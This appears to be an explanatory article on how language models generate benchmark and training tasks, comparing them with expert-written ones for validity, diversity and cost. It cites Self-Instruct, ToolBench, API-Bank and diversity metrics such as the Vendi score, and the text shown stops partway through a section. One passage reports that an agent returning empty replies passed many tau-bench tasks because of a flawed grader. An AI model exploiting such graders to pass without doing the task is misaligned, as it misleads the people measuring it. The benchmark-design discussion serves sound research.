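# Benchmark tasks generated by language models compared with tasks written by experts: variety, solvability, realism and cost

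## What is a benchmark task, and how does a language model generate thousands of them?

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with rules for scoring them, that researchers use to measure and compare what language models can do. Early benchmarks consisted mostly of multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Many newer ones test agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling software functions to take actions such as sending an email or editing a file. Both kinds of benchmark need many tasks, because a score on only twenty is too noisy to distinguish two similar models.

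Benchmark tasks come from two main sources. Expert-written tasks are ones that people who know a field devise and solve before release. Generated tasks are ones whose instructions a language model writes, whether or not people check them afterwards. The generator is the model together with its prompts and filters. Generated sets can contain hundreds of thousands of tasks, but researchers keep finding near-duplicates in them, as well as tasks that nobody could complete. Expert-written sets are small and expensive, and they also contain errors.

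### The parts of a task

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates the software of an ordinary office, with a calendar of 300 events, a mailbox of 500 emails, and databases of website visits, customers and projects. An agent has 26 functions for searching and changing these records. One task is to cancel the user's next meeting with Carlos.

That request is the instruction. The five databases and 26 functions are the data and tools that come with it. (A tool is any function that a model can call to fetch information or change something; many papers call it an API.) The reference solution is whatever the benchmark treats as correct. Here it is a final state in which that one meeting is gone from the calendar and every other record is unchanged. The grader is the rule, program or model that decides whether an attempt passes. WorkBench's grader is a program that compares all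 five databases with the reference state. *SkillsBench* (2026), which measures how much packaged know-how helps agents, has the same four parts under the names instruction, environment, oracle and verifier.

A reference solution can also be a sentence, a number or a list of expected function calls, and the choice affects which attempts pass. Styles and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to add an item to a project board called "Front End", gets an error message with the correct spelling, "Front end", and tries again. The attempt passes because the final database is right. A grader that compared the agent's calls with an expected list could have failed it for the extra call. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. The transcript may end with the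 agent saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

### Solvable, valid, diverse

A task is solvable if someone can complete it with the information and tools it supplies. The Carlos task becomes unsolvable if the function for deleting events is removed, or if the calendar lists two people called Carlos, each with a meeting at nine tomorrow, and nothing indicates which one the user means. A task is still solvable when the correct outcome is to change nothing, as with a request to cancel the meetings on a day that has none. About 18% of WorkBench's tasks are of this kind, and their reference state is the unchanged database.

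A valid task is solvable, tests what its makers intend, and has a correct reference solution and grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) breaks this into two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity holds when a pass from the grader means the agent succeeded. One of the paper's examples of failure is τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that deliberately includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because the grader scored doing nothing the same as a correct refusal. By the same reasoning, an agent that left WorkBench's databases unchanged would pass about 18% of that benchmark's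 tasks.

Builders can catch some of these faults automatically. For *TerminalWorld* (2026), a set of 1,530 command-line tasks, the builders run each reference solution and require every test to pass, then run the tests without a solution and require every one to fail. *FACET* (2026) applies the same two checks to its generated terminal tasks, each in a clean copy of the environment. A successful reference solution proves that the tests can be passed, but not that the instructions give a newcomer enough information to pass them. Anthropic describes such a fault in Terminal-Bench, another command-line benchmark, where a task can ask for a script without naming a file path while the tests look for it at one particular path. A reference solution would still pass if its writer knew the tests. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic considers a task probably broken if a leading model fails it on every one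 of many tries.

The diversity of a set of tasks is how much they differ from one another in wording, in meaning, in the steps they require or in how models respond to them. Its coverage is how much of the range of possible tasks it includes. WorkBench's 690 tasks come from 69 templates, ten from each. A template is a task with blanks that a program fills in. A program that compares strings would count ten requests to cancel the next meeting, each naming a different colleague, as different tasks, but they need the same steps, and a model that fails one will probably fail most of the others. A diverse set can still have low coverage. For example, a thousand calendar requests could vary widely in phrasing and difficulty but include nothing about expense claims.

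### Self-Instruct: 175 tasks become 52,000

Language models first generated tasks on a large scale as training data. *Self-Instruct* (2022), from a group at the University of Washington, introduced a method that several later projects borrowed. The group used tasks written by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to train the same model to follow instructions.

The group and their labmates first wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each an instruction with one worked example. To get new instructions, a program drew eight existing ones, six written by people and two generated earlier by GPT-3, and put them in a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The list ended at "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continued it with up to seven new instructions. The two generated examples were included to make the new instructions less like the seeds.

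A task also needs inputs and outputs, so GPT-3 had to write those too. For most instructions, it wrote an input and then the output. This order worked badly for classification tasks, where the output is one of a short list of labels. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly wrote sentences without any. The group had GPT-3 first identify the classification tasks, with 31 seed instructions as a guide. For those tasks, GPT-3 then chose a label and wrote an input to match.

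*Self-Instruct* adds a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction is below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and in its usual form divides twice that length by the total number of words in both. "Cancel my next meeting with Carlos" and "Cancel my next meeting with Sarah" share five of their six words, so they score 0.83 and the filter would drop whichever came later. "Call off the upcoming appointment I have with Carlos" asks for the same thing as the first sentence but scores only 0.27 against it, so it would be added. Other rules remove exact duplicates, identical inputs with conflicting outputs, instructions of unusual length, and instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process. The final pool has 52,445 instructions and 82,439 input–output pairs.

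The group then checked a sample. They drew 200 instructions at random with one input–output pair each, and one of the group judged every part:

| Part of the data point | Share judged sound |
|---|---|
| Instruction (makes sense as a task) | 92% |
| Input (suits the instruction) | 79% |
| Output (answers correctly) | 58% |
| All three together | 54% |

So about 46% of the data points had some problem. That figure is rough because it comes from a single judge and 200 data points; sampling error alone is about seven points either way. The order of the rows is more informative. GPT-3 nearly always produced a valid task, was less reliable at supplying suitable input for it, and got the answer wrong in two cases out of five. One generated instruction is to write a story by picking words from a given list, but no list follows. Another is to find which of several interview candidates has the highest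 salary, but the input contains only rows of consecutive numbers. The generated answer to "What is your salary?" is a fragment of Python code.

These are faults of a 2020 model that was not trained to follow instructions, and generators have improved a great deal since then. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, had annotators review results on 750 tasks from a generator that draws on several current model families. The annotators judged 99% of the questions valid but found the reference answer fully correct in only 79% of cases. The review criteria differ slightly from those used in 2022, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but the reference answers are still less reliable than the questions.

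### Why a test is less forgiving than a training set

The faulty data still worked for its original purpose, which was training a model. Training on it raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a 100-point scale of ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answers. *Self-Instruct* attributes this to most of the bad examples still being in the right format or partly correct, which a model can learn from. When a better model rewrote all the outputs, with the instructions and inputs unchanged, a model trained on the cleaner data did another 10% better.

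Flawed tasks distort a benchmark's results because every task counts directly toward the score. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, a model that would pass 90% of the sound ones scores 72%, and one that would pass 80% scores 64%. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to eight, and no model can score above 80%. A wrong reference solution can do more harm than an impossible task, because a model that answers correctly fails while any model that makes the same mistake passes.

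Label errors do more damage as models improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are labelled with wrong answers, and a model solves all of those tasks correctly and 97% of the rest, it appears to fail on nearly 8% of the set. Almost two thirds of those apparent failures come from the wrong labels, so it is hard to tell from the score whether the model still makes real mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that label errors had hidden the leading early-2025 models' continued failures on simple material, including school-level word problems.

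Faults change scores more in some benchmarks than in others. Zhu and colleagues report cases where faults in the set-up or grading shifted measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. The effect was smaller in Kamiński and colleagues' own benchmark, where 104 of the 750 tasks did not fully agree with their reference runs. Removing those tasks raised every model's score by about six points but did not change the ranking. Even a fair number of faults can therefore leave a ranking unchanged, at least when they affect all models alike, but they still make the measured success rates inaccurate.

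Self-Instruct tested its model on 119 existing tasks and 252 new ones written by hand, not on generated tasks of this quality. For the new tasks, the researchers started from areas where people might want help, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming, and then wrote an instruction, an input and a reference output for each task. Two of the task writers graded the responses on a four-level scale.

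### ToolBench: the tools come first

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) extended task generation to tool use in *ToolLLM*. To build their dataset, ToolBench, they collected 10,853 web services with 53,190 functions from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers publish such services. They dropped those that failed, responded slowly or returned junk, which left 3,451 services with 16,464 functions in 49 categories such as sports, finance and weather.

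Qin and colleagues next sampled functions and had ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) write requests for them. For requests about one service, they went through the services in turn. For requests that span several, random combinations usually produced unrelated tools, so they drew two to five services from the same category or collection and took at most three functions from each. They gave ChatGPT the documentation of the sampled functions and three human-written examples from a small set. They told it to write ten varied user requests, each using several functions, and to make up any details the functions needed, such as street names, company names and IP addresses.

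The prompt for generating requests that combine several services includes an example built from basketball news, cat facts and hotels. The imagined user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and throw a party for its birth, and asks for cat facts and NBA news for inspiration, plus a suitable hotel in central Houston. The services were chosen first, and the request had to connect them. Qin and colleagues deliberately chose this order over brainstorming requests and then searching for tools that fit. It lets them cover every function in a catalogue of 16,000, which no group of people thinking up requests would manage. But how well the requests cover what people want depends on how well the catalogue does, and the procedure includes no check of this.

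After removing requests that named functions outside the sample, Qin and colleagues had nearly 200,000 left, but no solutions to them. For each request, they gave ChatGPT the sampled functions and had it look for a working chain of calls, with the services returning real responses. A model that only works forward tends to repeat an early mistake, so they let ChatGPT return to an earlier step at any point and try a different call, until it produced a final answer or gave up. In a comparison on ChatGPT, the pass rate was 63.8% with this search and 35.3% with the method that only works forward. Qin and colleagues kept only the successful searches, which gave 126,486 pairs of request and solution path.

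The model that wrote the request therefore also writes the reference solution, as the last step. If ChatGPT finds no solution, the request may be impossible or just too hard for ChatGPT, and a failed search doesn't show which. Dropping all such requests removes many impossible ones, but also some of the hardest solvable ones.

ToolBench was training data, but Qin and colleagues also tested models on held-out requests from the same pipeline, using loose definitions of a solvable request and a pass. They count a request as solvable if, for example, at least one of the supplied tools is potentially helpful, so a request for cat facts and a hotel can count even if the tools can handle only half of it. They had no fixed reference solutions because the live services change over time and many paths may be acceptable. ChatGPT therefore also served as the grader, and its verdicts agreed with human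 annotators 87.1% of the time. Under the grading rules, a model that gives up still passes if the request is unsolvable, or if it has tried all the functions thoroughly and got nothing useful back. The pass rate therefore combines requests the model fulfilled with requests it gave up on for good reason.

### API-Bank: generated for training, human-made for testing

A few months earlier, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a language model to generate 1,888 training dialogues for *API-Bank* and had people make the 314 test dialogues.

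Li and colleagues first tried direct prompting, in which a model generates tasks from a description and nobody checks the output further. Their long prompt covered the variety of domains, the realism of the tools and the abilities to test. Only 5% of ChatGPT's output was usable, compared with 25% of GPT-4's. They then divided the job among five copies of ChatGPT with different prompts. The first proposed domains such as healthcare or fitness, and the second invented functions for each domain. The third picked some of those functions and wrote a user request that they could fulfil. The fourth wrote the calls, made up the functions' responses and composed the reply to the user. The fifth checked the results and discarded 35% of them. Annotators found 94% of a sample of 100 surviving dialogues usable, which suggests that much of the trouble with direct prompting came from asking for everything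 at once. However, the functions in these dialogues do not exist, so nobody could run a call to see whether it worked, and "usable" here means that a careful reader found nothing wrong.

For the test dialogues, Li and colleagues surveyed more than 500 prospective users and then had engineers program 73 working functions, which took 98 person-days. Computer science students wrote the dialogues. Two students discussed how to annotate each one, two others checked it, and the system executed the calls as they worked. Even with working tools and two reviewers, 21.5% of the 400 dialogues were unusable, and Li and colleagues discarded them before release. The remaining 314 contain 753 calls. Each dialogue cost about $8, compared with $0.10 for a generated one.

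The students also started from the tools. For the simplest kind of dialogue, they received randomly sampled functions and had to think of a request that those functions could resolve. For the more complex kinds, they received a set of one to five functions and wrote nothing if the set could not serve any sensible request. ToolBench instead prompts its model for ten requests whatever the functions are, which leads to contrived requests such as the one that involves a cat and a basketball player's name.

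### Starting from the tools, starting from a need

Generators have changed since 2023, but Kamiński and colleagues still describe the prevailing approach as choosing a set of tools first and then writing a task that uses them. *TOUCAN* (2025), a training set of more than 1.5 million recorded runs, takes its tools from 495 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering software tools to language models. Its pipeline picks one or more servers and has a model write tasks for them. For *MCP-Bench*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) look for chains in which one tool's output can serve as another's input, and have a model turn each chain into a request. They then filter the requests for solvability and realism, rewrite them without tool names, and inspect the results by hand.

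The rewriting helps. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks is far better than the one about the cat. The user is planning a week of hiking and camping from Denver, as plenty of people do, and describes it in a natural tone. But the user also wants park alerts, visitor-centre hours, campsites, events, the weather each morning and night, nearby hotels, and the distance, elevation change and turn-by-turn directions for every leg of the drive. The available tools include a function for nearly every item, so the request still seems to be built from the list of tools.

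Other designs change the order of the steps. *ToolHop* (2025) is "query-driven", meaning that it starts with a question that takes several steps to answer and then provides a tool for each step. Kamiński and colleagues' generator first has an agent pursue a goal on live servers. A model writes up the run as a task only if the agent succeeds, and the run's effects serve as the reference solution. An automatic check against the recorded run then rejects roughly a quarter of these write-ups. This addresses the weakness of ToolBench, whose requests were written before anyone knew whether they could be fulfilled. However, the goals still come from a model that has read through the servers' tools. *TerminalWorld* instead derives its tasks from existing recordings of terminal sessions.

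An expert usually works in the opposite order, starting with a need, then writing the task and solving it. Anthropic recommends beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in the bug tracker and the support queue. Two specialists should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes, and they should be able to pass the task themselves. An expert who writes the Carlos task knows that people cancel meetings, phrases the request as a colleague would, then opens the calendar and tries to complete it. If there are two people called Carlos, or no way to delete an event, the expert finds out within minutes and rewrites the task. When a model generates the task, such faults have to be caught by a filter that checks for them.

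Experts are limited to the tasks they can think of. Li and colleagues' annotators proposed about 100 functions for API-Bank, while the five copies of ChatGPT produced 2,138 across 1,000 domains.

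## Why do generated tasks resemble one another?

API-Bank's generator could cover 1,000 domains because it proposed the domains first, so later prompts started from different ones. A generator without such a step gets the same prompt hundreds of times and returns many versions of a few ideas. Researchers give four explanations: repeated sampling favours the likeliest ideas, training narrows what a model produces, generators imitate their seed examples, and quality filters discard unusual tasks. Experiments support the sampling and training explanations well. There are fewer results on seeds and filters, and they partly conflict.

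### One prompt and its likeliest ideas

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a prompt and draws from them. Separate calls share no memory, so the fiftieth call is as likely to produce a given task as the first. Suppose a model asked for a calendar task gives a 30% probability to cancelling a meeting and 1% to finding a time that suits three time zones. Fifty calls will produce about fifteen cancellations, and there is a 60% chance that none will produce the time-zone task. This happens with any lopsided distribution, however good the model is.

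Some of these distributions are extremely lopsided. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the prompts specified an even spread over several options, but more than 94% of calls returned the same one. Raising the temperature, the usual remedy, flattens the probabilities before each draw but can still leave one option heavily favoured. For some of the prompts, the most likely option led by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature halves that gap, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

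Models repeat themselves even on open-ended requests, which leave more room for variety. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such requests from real conversations and drew 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, a range that Jiang and colleagues give only as a guide to the scale.

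For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor that makes time a river and another that makes it a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, because their same-request pairs scored above 0.8 roughly two to three times as often.

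Direct counts of ideas also show strong repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 more recent models and had a language model label what each one compares time to. A river appears in 80.5% of them. People might choose a river nearly as often, since the image goes back at least to Heraclitus. There is still no comparison with human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

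Changing the prompt reduces repetition, which suggests that a fixed prompt is part of the cause. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) compared requests for lists of ten items with and without a random word or sentence in front. The random text increased the number of different items and made the most common ones less frequent. Asking for several tasks in one call also helps, because the model then generates each task with the earlier ones in its context. However, this does not remove all repetition. Model-written questions about a document tend to focus on its most conspicuous passage, and in *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), requesting four questions on different aspects only reduced this tendency.

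Using several models as generators may add less variety than it seems to. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". They mention shared training data and training on other models' output as possible reasons, but tested neither. The lower end of their range is no higher than the typical similarity between different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison, so some pairs of models may differ more than the averages suggest.

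### Training narrows the range further

A base model has only learned to continue text. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it on example answers and then usually on preferences (judgements about which of two answers is better). *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, by having each generate 1,000 school maths problems. The average similarity was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the assistant, even though the assistant ran at a higher temperature. Each version also wrote 500 messages for online newsgroups, choosing the newsgroup itself. The base model covered 19 of the 20 newsgroups and the assistant 14. However, the base model's output was generally less realistic.

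Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation for the part that preferences play. They argue that the people who judge answers favour familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. Write π_ref(y) for the base model's probability of producing answer y, which serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. The reward that the judges' preferences teach the model is then

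r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the taste for typical text. (The full version also has a noise term.) Preference training raises the reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to the base model. The best solution to this trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

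Among equally good answers, the exponential factor is the same, so only the power γ, which exceeds 1 whenever α is positive, changes their relative probabilities. Suppose three equally good task ideas have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in the base model, and γ is 3. After training, the probabilities are 78%, 17% and 5%, so the most likely idea gains even though it is no better than the others.

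Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption about judges on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had equal ratings for correctness, but the more typical one tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 when one base model was used to measure typicality and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. This supports the assumption that judges prefer typical answers, though part of the effect may be a preference for better writing, since equally correct answers can still differ in clarity. Zhang and colleagues then derive that this preference makes models' output less varied, assuming that training reaches the best solution. The derivation does not measure how much of the narrowing in any real model comes from this cause.

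Comparisons of successive training stages show that preferences cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues had models from the open Tülu 3 family continue poems, and scored diversity as one minus the average similarity. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, and then to 10.8% after preference training. More than half of the original diversity was therefore lost before preference training began.

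Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that when models lose diversity varies with the training data. They followed two branches of Olmo 3, another open model family, on 15 tasks. One branch, trained on reasoning written by two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in fine-tuning and another 4 percentage points in preference training. The other, trained on a broader mix of sources, lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23 points in preference training. Both ended with little more than a third of the original diversity. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the data, because the second branch started from a fine-tuned copy of the first. They also tested models trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning, without either stage, and these kept 93% of its diversity on average.

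Fine-tuning does not always make a model's outputs less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also be more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and the data. Some of the lost diversity is also harmless, because it comes from producing fewer wrong answers, which vary more than right ones. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, 83% of the decline in diversity remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. A task generator that stops producing broken tasks will likewise look less diverse.

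A trained model can produce more variety than it shows when asked for one item at a time. After preference training, the Tülu model's score on the poems rose from 10.8% to about 30% when the prompt asked for five continuations with a probability for each. So the narrowing from training and the effect of repeating a prompt combine, and a different prompt can undo some of both. Karouzos and colleagues found no such recovery when they made a reasoning model answer without its reasoning, but that did not change what the prompt asked for.

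### Seed examples and quality filters

A generator may copy more than the format of the seed examples it is shown. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues saw this most clearly in a set of questions about the output of computer programs. The base model's questions had an average similarity of 0.468, compared with 0.389 for the assistant's, whereas in the other three sets the assistant's questions were more alike. The researchers found that the base model was repeating phrases from the three examples in its prompt. Self-Instruct's designers mixed generated examples into their prompts to guard against such copying.

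Examples in the prompt can also make a model's output more varied. In *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024), chat models wrote more varied biographies when given more examples, though the gain levelled off after a few. When Zhu, Asawa and colleagues gave GPT-4o a fresh random selection of examples in every call, the average similarity of its emails fell from 0.574 to 0.511, but the average similarity of its maths problems rose from 0.427 to 0.463. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (2024) concludes that diversity depends strongly on the number of seeds and how a generator transforms them. Models do imitate their examples, but these results do not show how much of the repetition in a typical benchmark comes from imitation.

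Quality filters could make a set of tasks less varied if they rejected unusual tasks more often. ToolBench, which dropped every request that ChatGPT could not solve, might have this problem. *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. GPT-4o altered and combined existing Python problems, solved the new ones and wrote tests for them. Garg and colleagues then removed problems whose solutions failed the tests and had the model clarify the wording of the rest. The resulting sets were less novel than the raw output. They suggest that GPT-4o has memorised solutions to familiar problems and fails more often on unfamiliar ones, which is plausible but untested. Their novelty score also measures distance from the seed problems, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the tasks resemble one another more.

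A language model that judges tasks by how realistic they look could have a similar effect. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues asked a strong model to pick out the one generated item among three real ones. On some sets it did worse than chance, and they suspect that it mistook unusual real items for generated ones. A filter with that bias would remove unusual tasks.

*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), by contrast, reports that filtering its questions on German law mainly removed noise and redundancy, not the rare questions that draw on more than one section of the law. A reviewer model checked 31,777 generated questions against the text of the statute and kept 23,905. The results may differ because the filters check different things. A hard problem is more likely to fail if the generator has to solve it, whereas an unusual question can agree with a statute as well as a common one does.

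Pipelines can seldom omit the filters. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a pipeline that generates requests for tool-using agents produced roughly 20% to 50% unusable output at individual stages until its builders tightened the checks.

### Four measures of diversity and what they miss

**Word entropy** measures how varied the vocabulary of a set is. If p_w is the share of all words in the set that are the word w, the entropy is −Σ p_w log p_w. It is 0 if the set contains only one distinct word, and it rises as the vocabulary grows and the words' shares become more even. It doesn't measure meaning, so rewording a request to cancel the meeting with Carlos can raise it without adding a new task. Assistant models produce a lot of this variety in wording. When Karouzos and colleagues had models write stories, the reasoning model scored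 higher than the base model for varied wording (0.80 against 0.23) but lower for varied meaning (0.20 against 0.54).

**Mean embedding distance** is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of tasks. Most rewordings of a task have embeddings close to the original's, but surface detail also affects the distance. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues got more varied maths problems by having GPT-4o write as different characters, and found that the extra variety was mostly in the story around the sum. Duplicates also barely change the average. Suppose a set of 500 tasks consists of 250 identical pairs, and tasks from different pairs are at distance 1. Only 250 of the 124,750 possible pairings match a task with its copy, so the mean distance is 0.998, compared with 1 for a set with no duplicates.

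**The Vendi score**, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoids this problem by estimating how many different items a set effectively contains. For n tasks, put the similarity of every pair into an n × n table K, with 1 for the similarity of each task to itself, and divide every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the resulting matrix are never negative and add up to 1. They describe how the set divides among independent directions of variation. The score is

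exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where 0 log 0 counts as 0.

Consider four tasks: two identical requests to cancel a meeting and two identical requests to add up expenses. The similarity is 1 within each pair and, for simplicity, 0 between the pairs. The matrix K/4 is then

```
0.25  0.25  0     0
0.25  0.25  0     0
0     0     0.25  0.25
0     0     0.25  0.25
```

Each two-by-two block has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, so the whole matrix has eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Then −Σ λ log λ is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = log 2, and the score is exp(log 2) = 2. Four tasks with nothing in common would have four eigenvalues of 0.25 and a score of 4. The set of 250 identical pairs scores 250, half the score of 500 unrelated tasks.

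In practice the similarity between different tasks is not 0, which lowers the score. If the meeting and expenses tasks have a similarity of 0.7, about the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different answers to one request, the eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15 and the score is only 1.5. Fifty different tasks with a similarity of 0.7 to one another score about 5.8. The score is therefore more useful for ranking sets than for counting distinct tasks, and two scores are comparable only if they use the same similarity function. It also does not measure quality or coverage, so a set of fifty very different but impossible requests would score well.

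**Behaviour diversity** measures how much tasks differ in which models pass them. The distance between two tasks is the share of models that pass one and fail the other, and behaviour diversity is the average distance over all pairs of tasks. If two tasks always produce the same pattern of passes and failures, one of them adds no information about which models are better. The measure doesn't need embeddings, but researchers have to run many models on every task.

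One weakness of the average is that it depends only on the models' pass rates. If a model passes k of n tasks, its results differ within k(n − k) pairs of tasks, whichever tasks it passes. The average over all pairs is therefore about 2p(1 − p), where p = k/n is the model's pass rate, and the behaviour diversity of the set is the mean of this value over the models. Behaviour diversity reaches its maximum of about 0.5 when every model passes half of the tasks. If the pass rates were equal, it would be practically the same for 500 different tasks as for 250 copies each of two tasks.

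Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and changed one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how far apart the topics were. A good measure should rank the sets correctly by diversity. No measure responded to only one of the three properties. Mean distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives, and Su and colleagues advise against it. On the Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, which first links the embeddings into a graph. Results for individual measures also varied with the embedding model. The sets contained single sentences, and whole tasks with data and tools may behave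 differently.

### GPT-4o mini against three human-made benchmarks

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of generated benchmarks using word entropy, mean embedding distance and behaviour diversity. They generated the tasks by direct prompting, giving GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a description of the ability to test and the format of the tasks, but no examples from existing benchmarks. They compared the results with three benchmarks made by people: MATH for mathematics, MMLU-Pro for knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and HellaSwag for common sense. They matched the sets in size, measured behaviour diversity with 21 models, and averaged over three runs.

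| Benchmark | Set | Word entropy | Embedding distance | Behaviour diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Generated | 7.11 | 0.621 | 0.366 |
| MATH | Human-made | 8.03 | 0.668 | 0.363 |
| MMLU-Pro | Generated | 9.61 | 0.726 | 0.394 |
| MMLU-Pro | Human-made | 10.40 | 0.731 | 0.311 |
| HellaSwag | Generated | 8.17 | 0.660 | 0.384 |
| HellaSwag | Human-made | 9.17 | 0.655 | 0.371 |

The generated sets had a narrower vocabulary in all three comparisons. If the entropies are in bits, the wording of the generated maths problems is as varied as that of a text that uses about 140 words equally often, while the wording of MATH is as varied as that of a text that uses about 260. The generated maths problems also had a clearly lower embedding distance, but the other two comparisons differed by only 0.005 each, in opposite directions. The generated sets had higher behaviour diversity in all three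 comparisons, slightly for MATH and HellaSwag and clearly for MMLU-Pro.

Generated tasks can vary in meaning but repeat their wording, because a model may write about many subjects in the same few sentence patterns. That would lower the word entropy of the commonsense tasks without bringing their embeddings closer together. Embeddings can also spread out without a clear increase in the number of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in the voice of a poet known for startling images, one measure of embedding spread more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance.

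Yuan and colleagues count higher behaviour diversity as a strength of direct prompting, but the table does not show that the generated tasks test a wider range of abilities. The measure depends only on pass rates, so the generated sets would score higher whenever the 21 models' pass rates on them were closer to 50%, even if the tasks were repetitive. Wrong reference answers can move pass rates towards 50%. A model that passes 95% of a sound set contributes 0.095 to the average. If a quarter of the reference answers are wrong, its pass rate drops to about 71% and its contribution rises to 0.41. Wrong answers were a real possibility here, because an automatic judge scored the generated maths answers at 0.69 for correctness on a scale where MATH scores 1. Differences in difficulty could also raise the diversity score.

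In a further experiment, Yuan and colleagues made the wording of generated maths tasks more varied without increasing behaviour diversity. They had GPT-4o mini write several candidates for each task and kept the one whose wording differed most from that of earlier tasks. This selection rule was bound to raise word entropy, which rose from 7.11 to 8.63. Embedding distance also rose, from 0.621 to 0.676, and both measures were then higher than for MATH. Behaviour diversity was almost unchanged, at 0.366 before and 0.365 after.

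In generated tool-use requests, too, some measures of diversity can improve while others do not. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* describes a generator that rewrites its requests over several rounds to make them more diverse. Most of the measures it was designed to raise improved, as did several others, but three measures, including one that compares sentence structure, showed no significant change.

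### Fifty requests, about eight tasks

*Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla, December 2025) estimated how many different tasks a generator produces when it gets the same request repeatedly. The tasks were Python exercises for beginners. Each request named a theme, such as cooking or superheroes, and a programming concept, such as loops or lists, and asked for a description, a solution and a set of tests. For each of the 20 combinations of four themes and five concepts, the open model Qwen3-235B wrote 50 exercises with each of three prompts.

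The plain prompt stated only the requirements, and a second version added an instruction to think step by step. The third, which Nguyen and colleagues call CreativeDC, divides the work into a divergent and a convergent phase. The model first lists unusual objects and situations that belong to the theme, ignoring the programming concept. It then turns one of them into an exercise on the concept, and if that fails, it tries another from the list. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a model that has to satisfy all the requirements at once settles on the first idea that fits.

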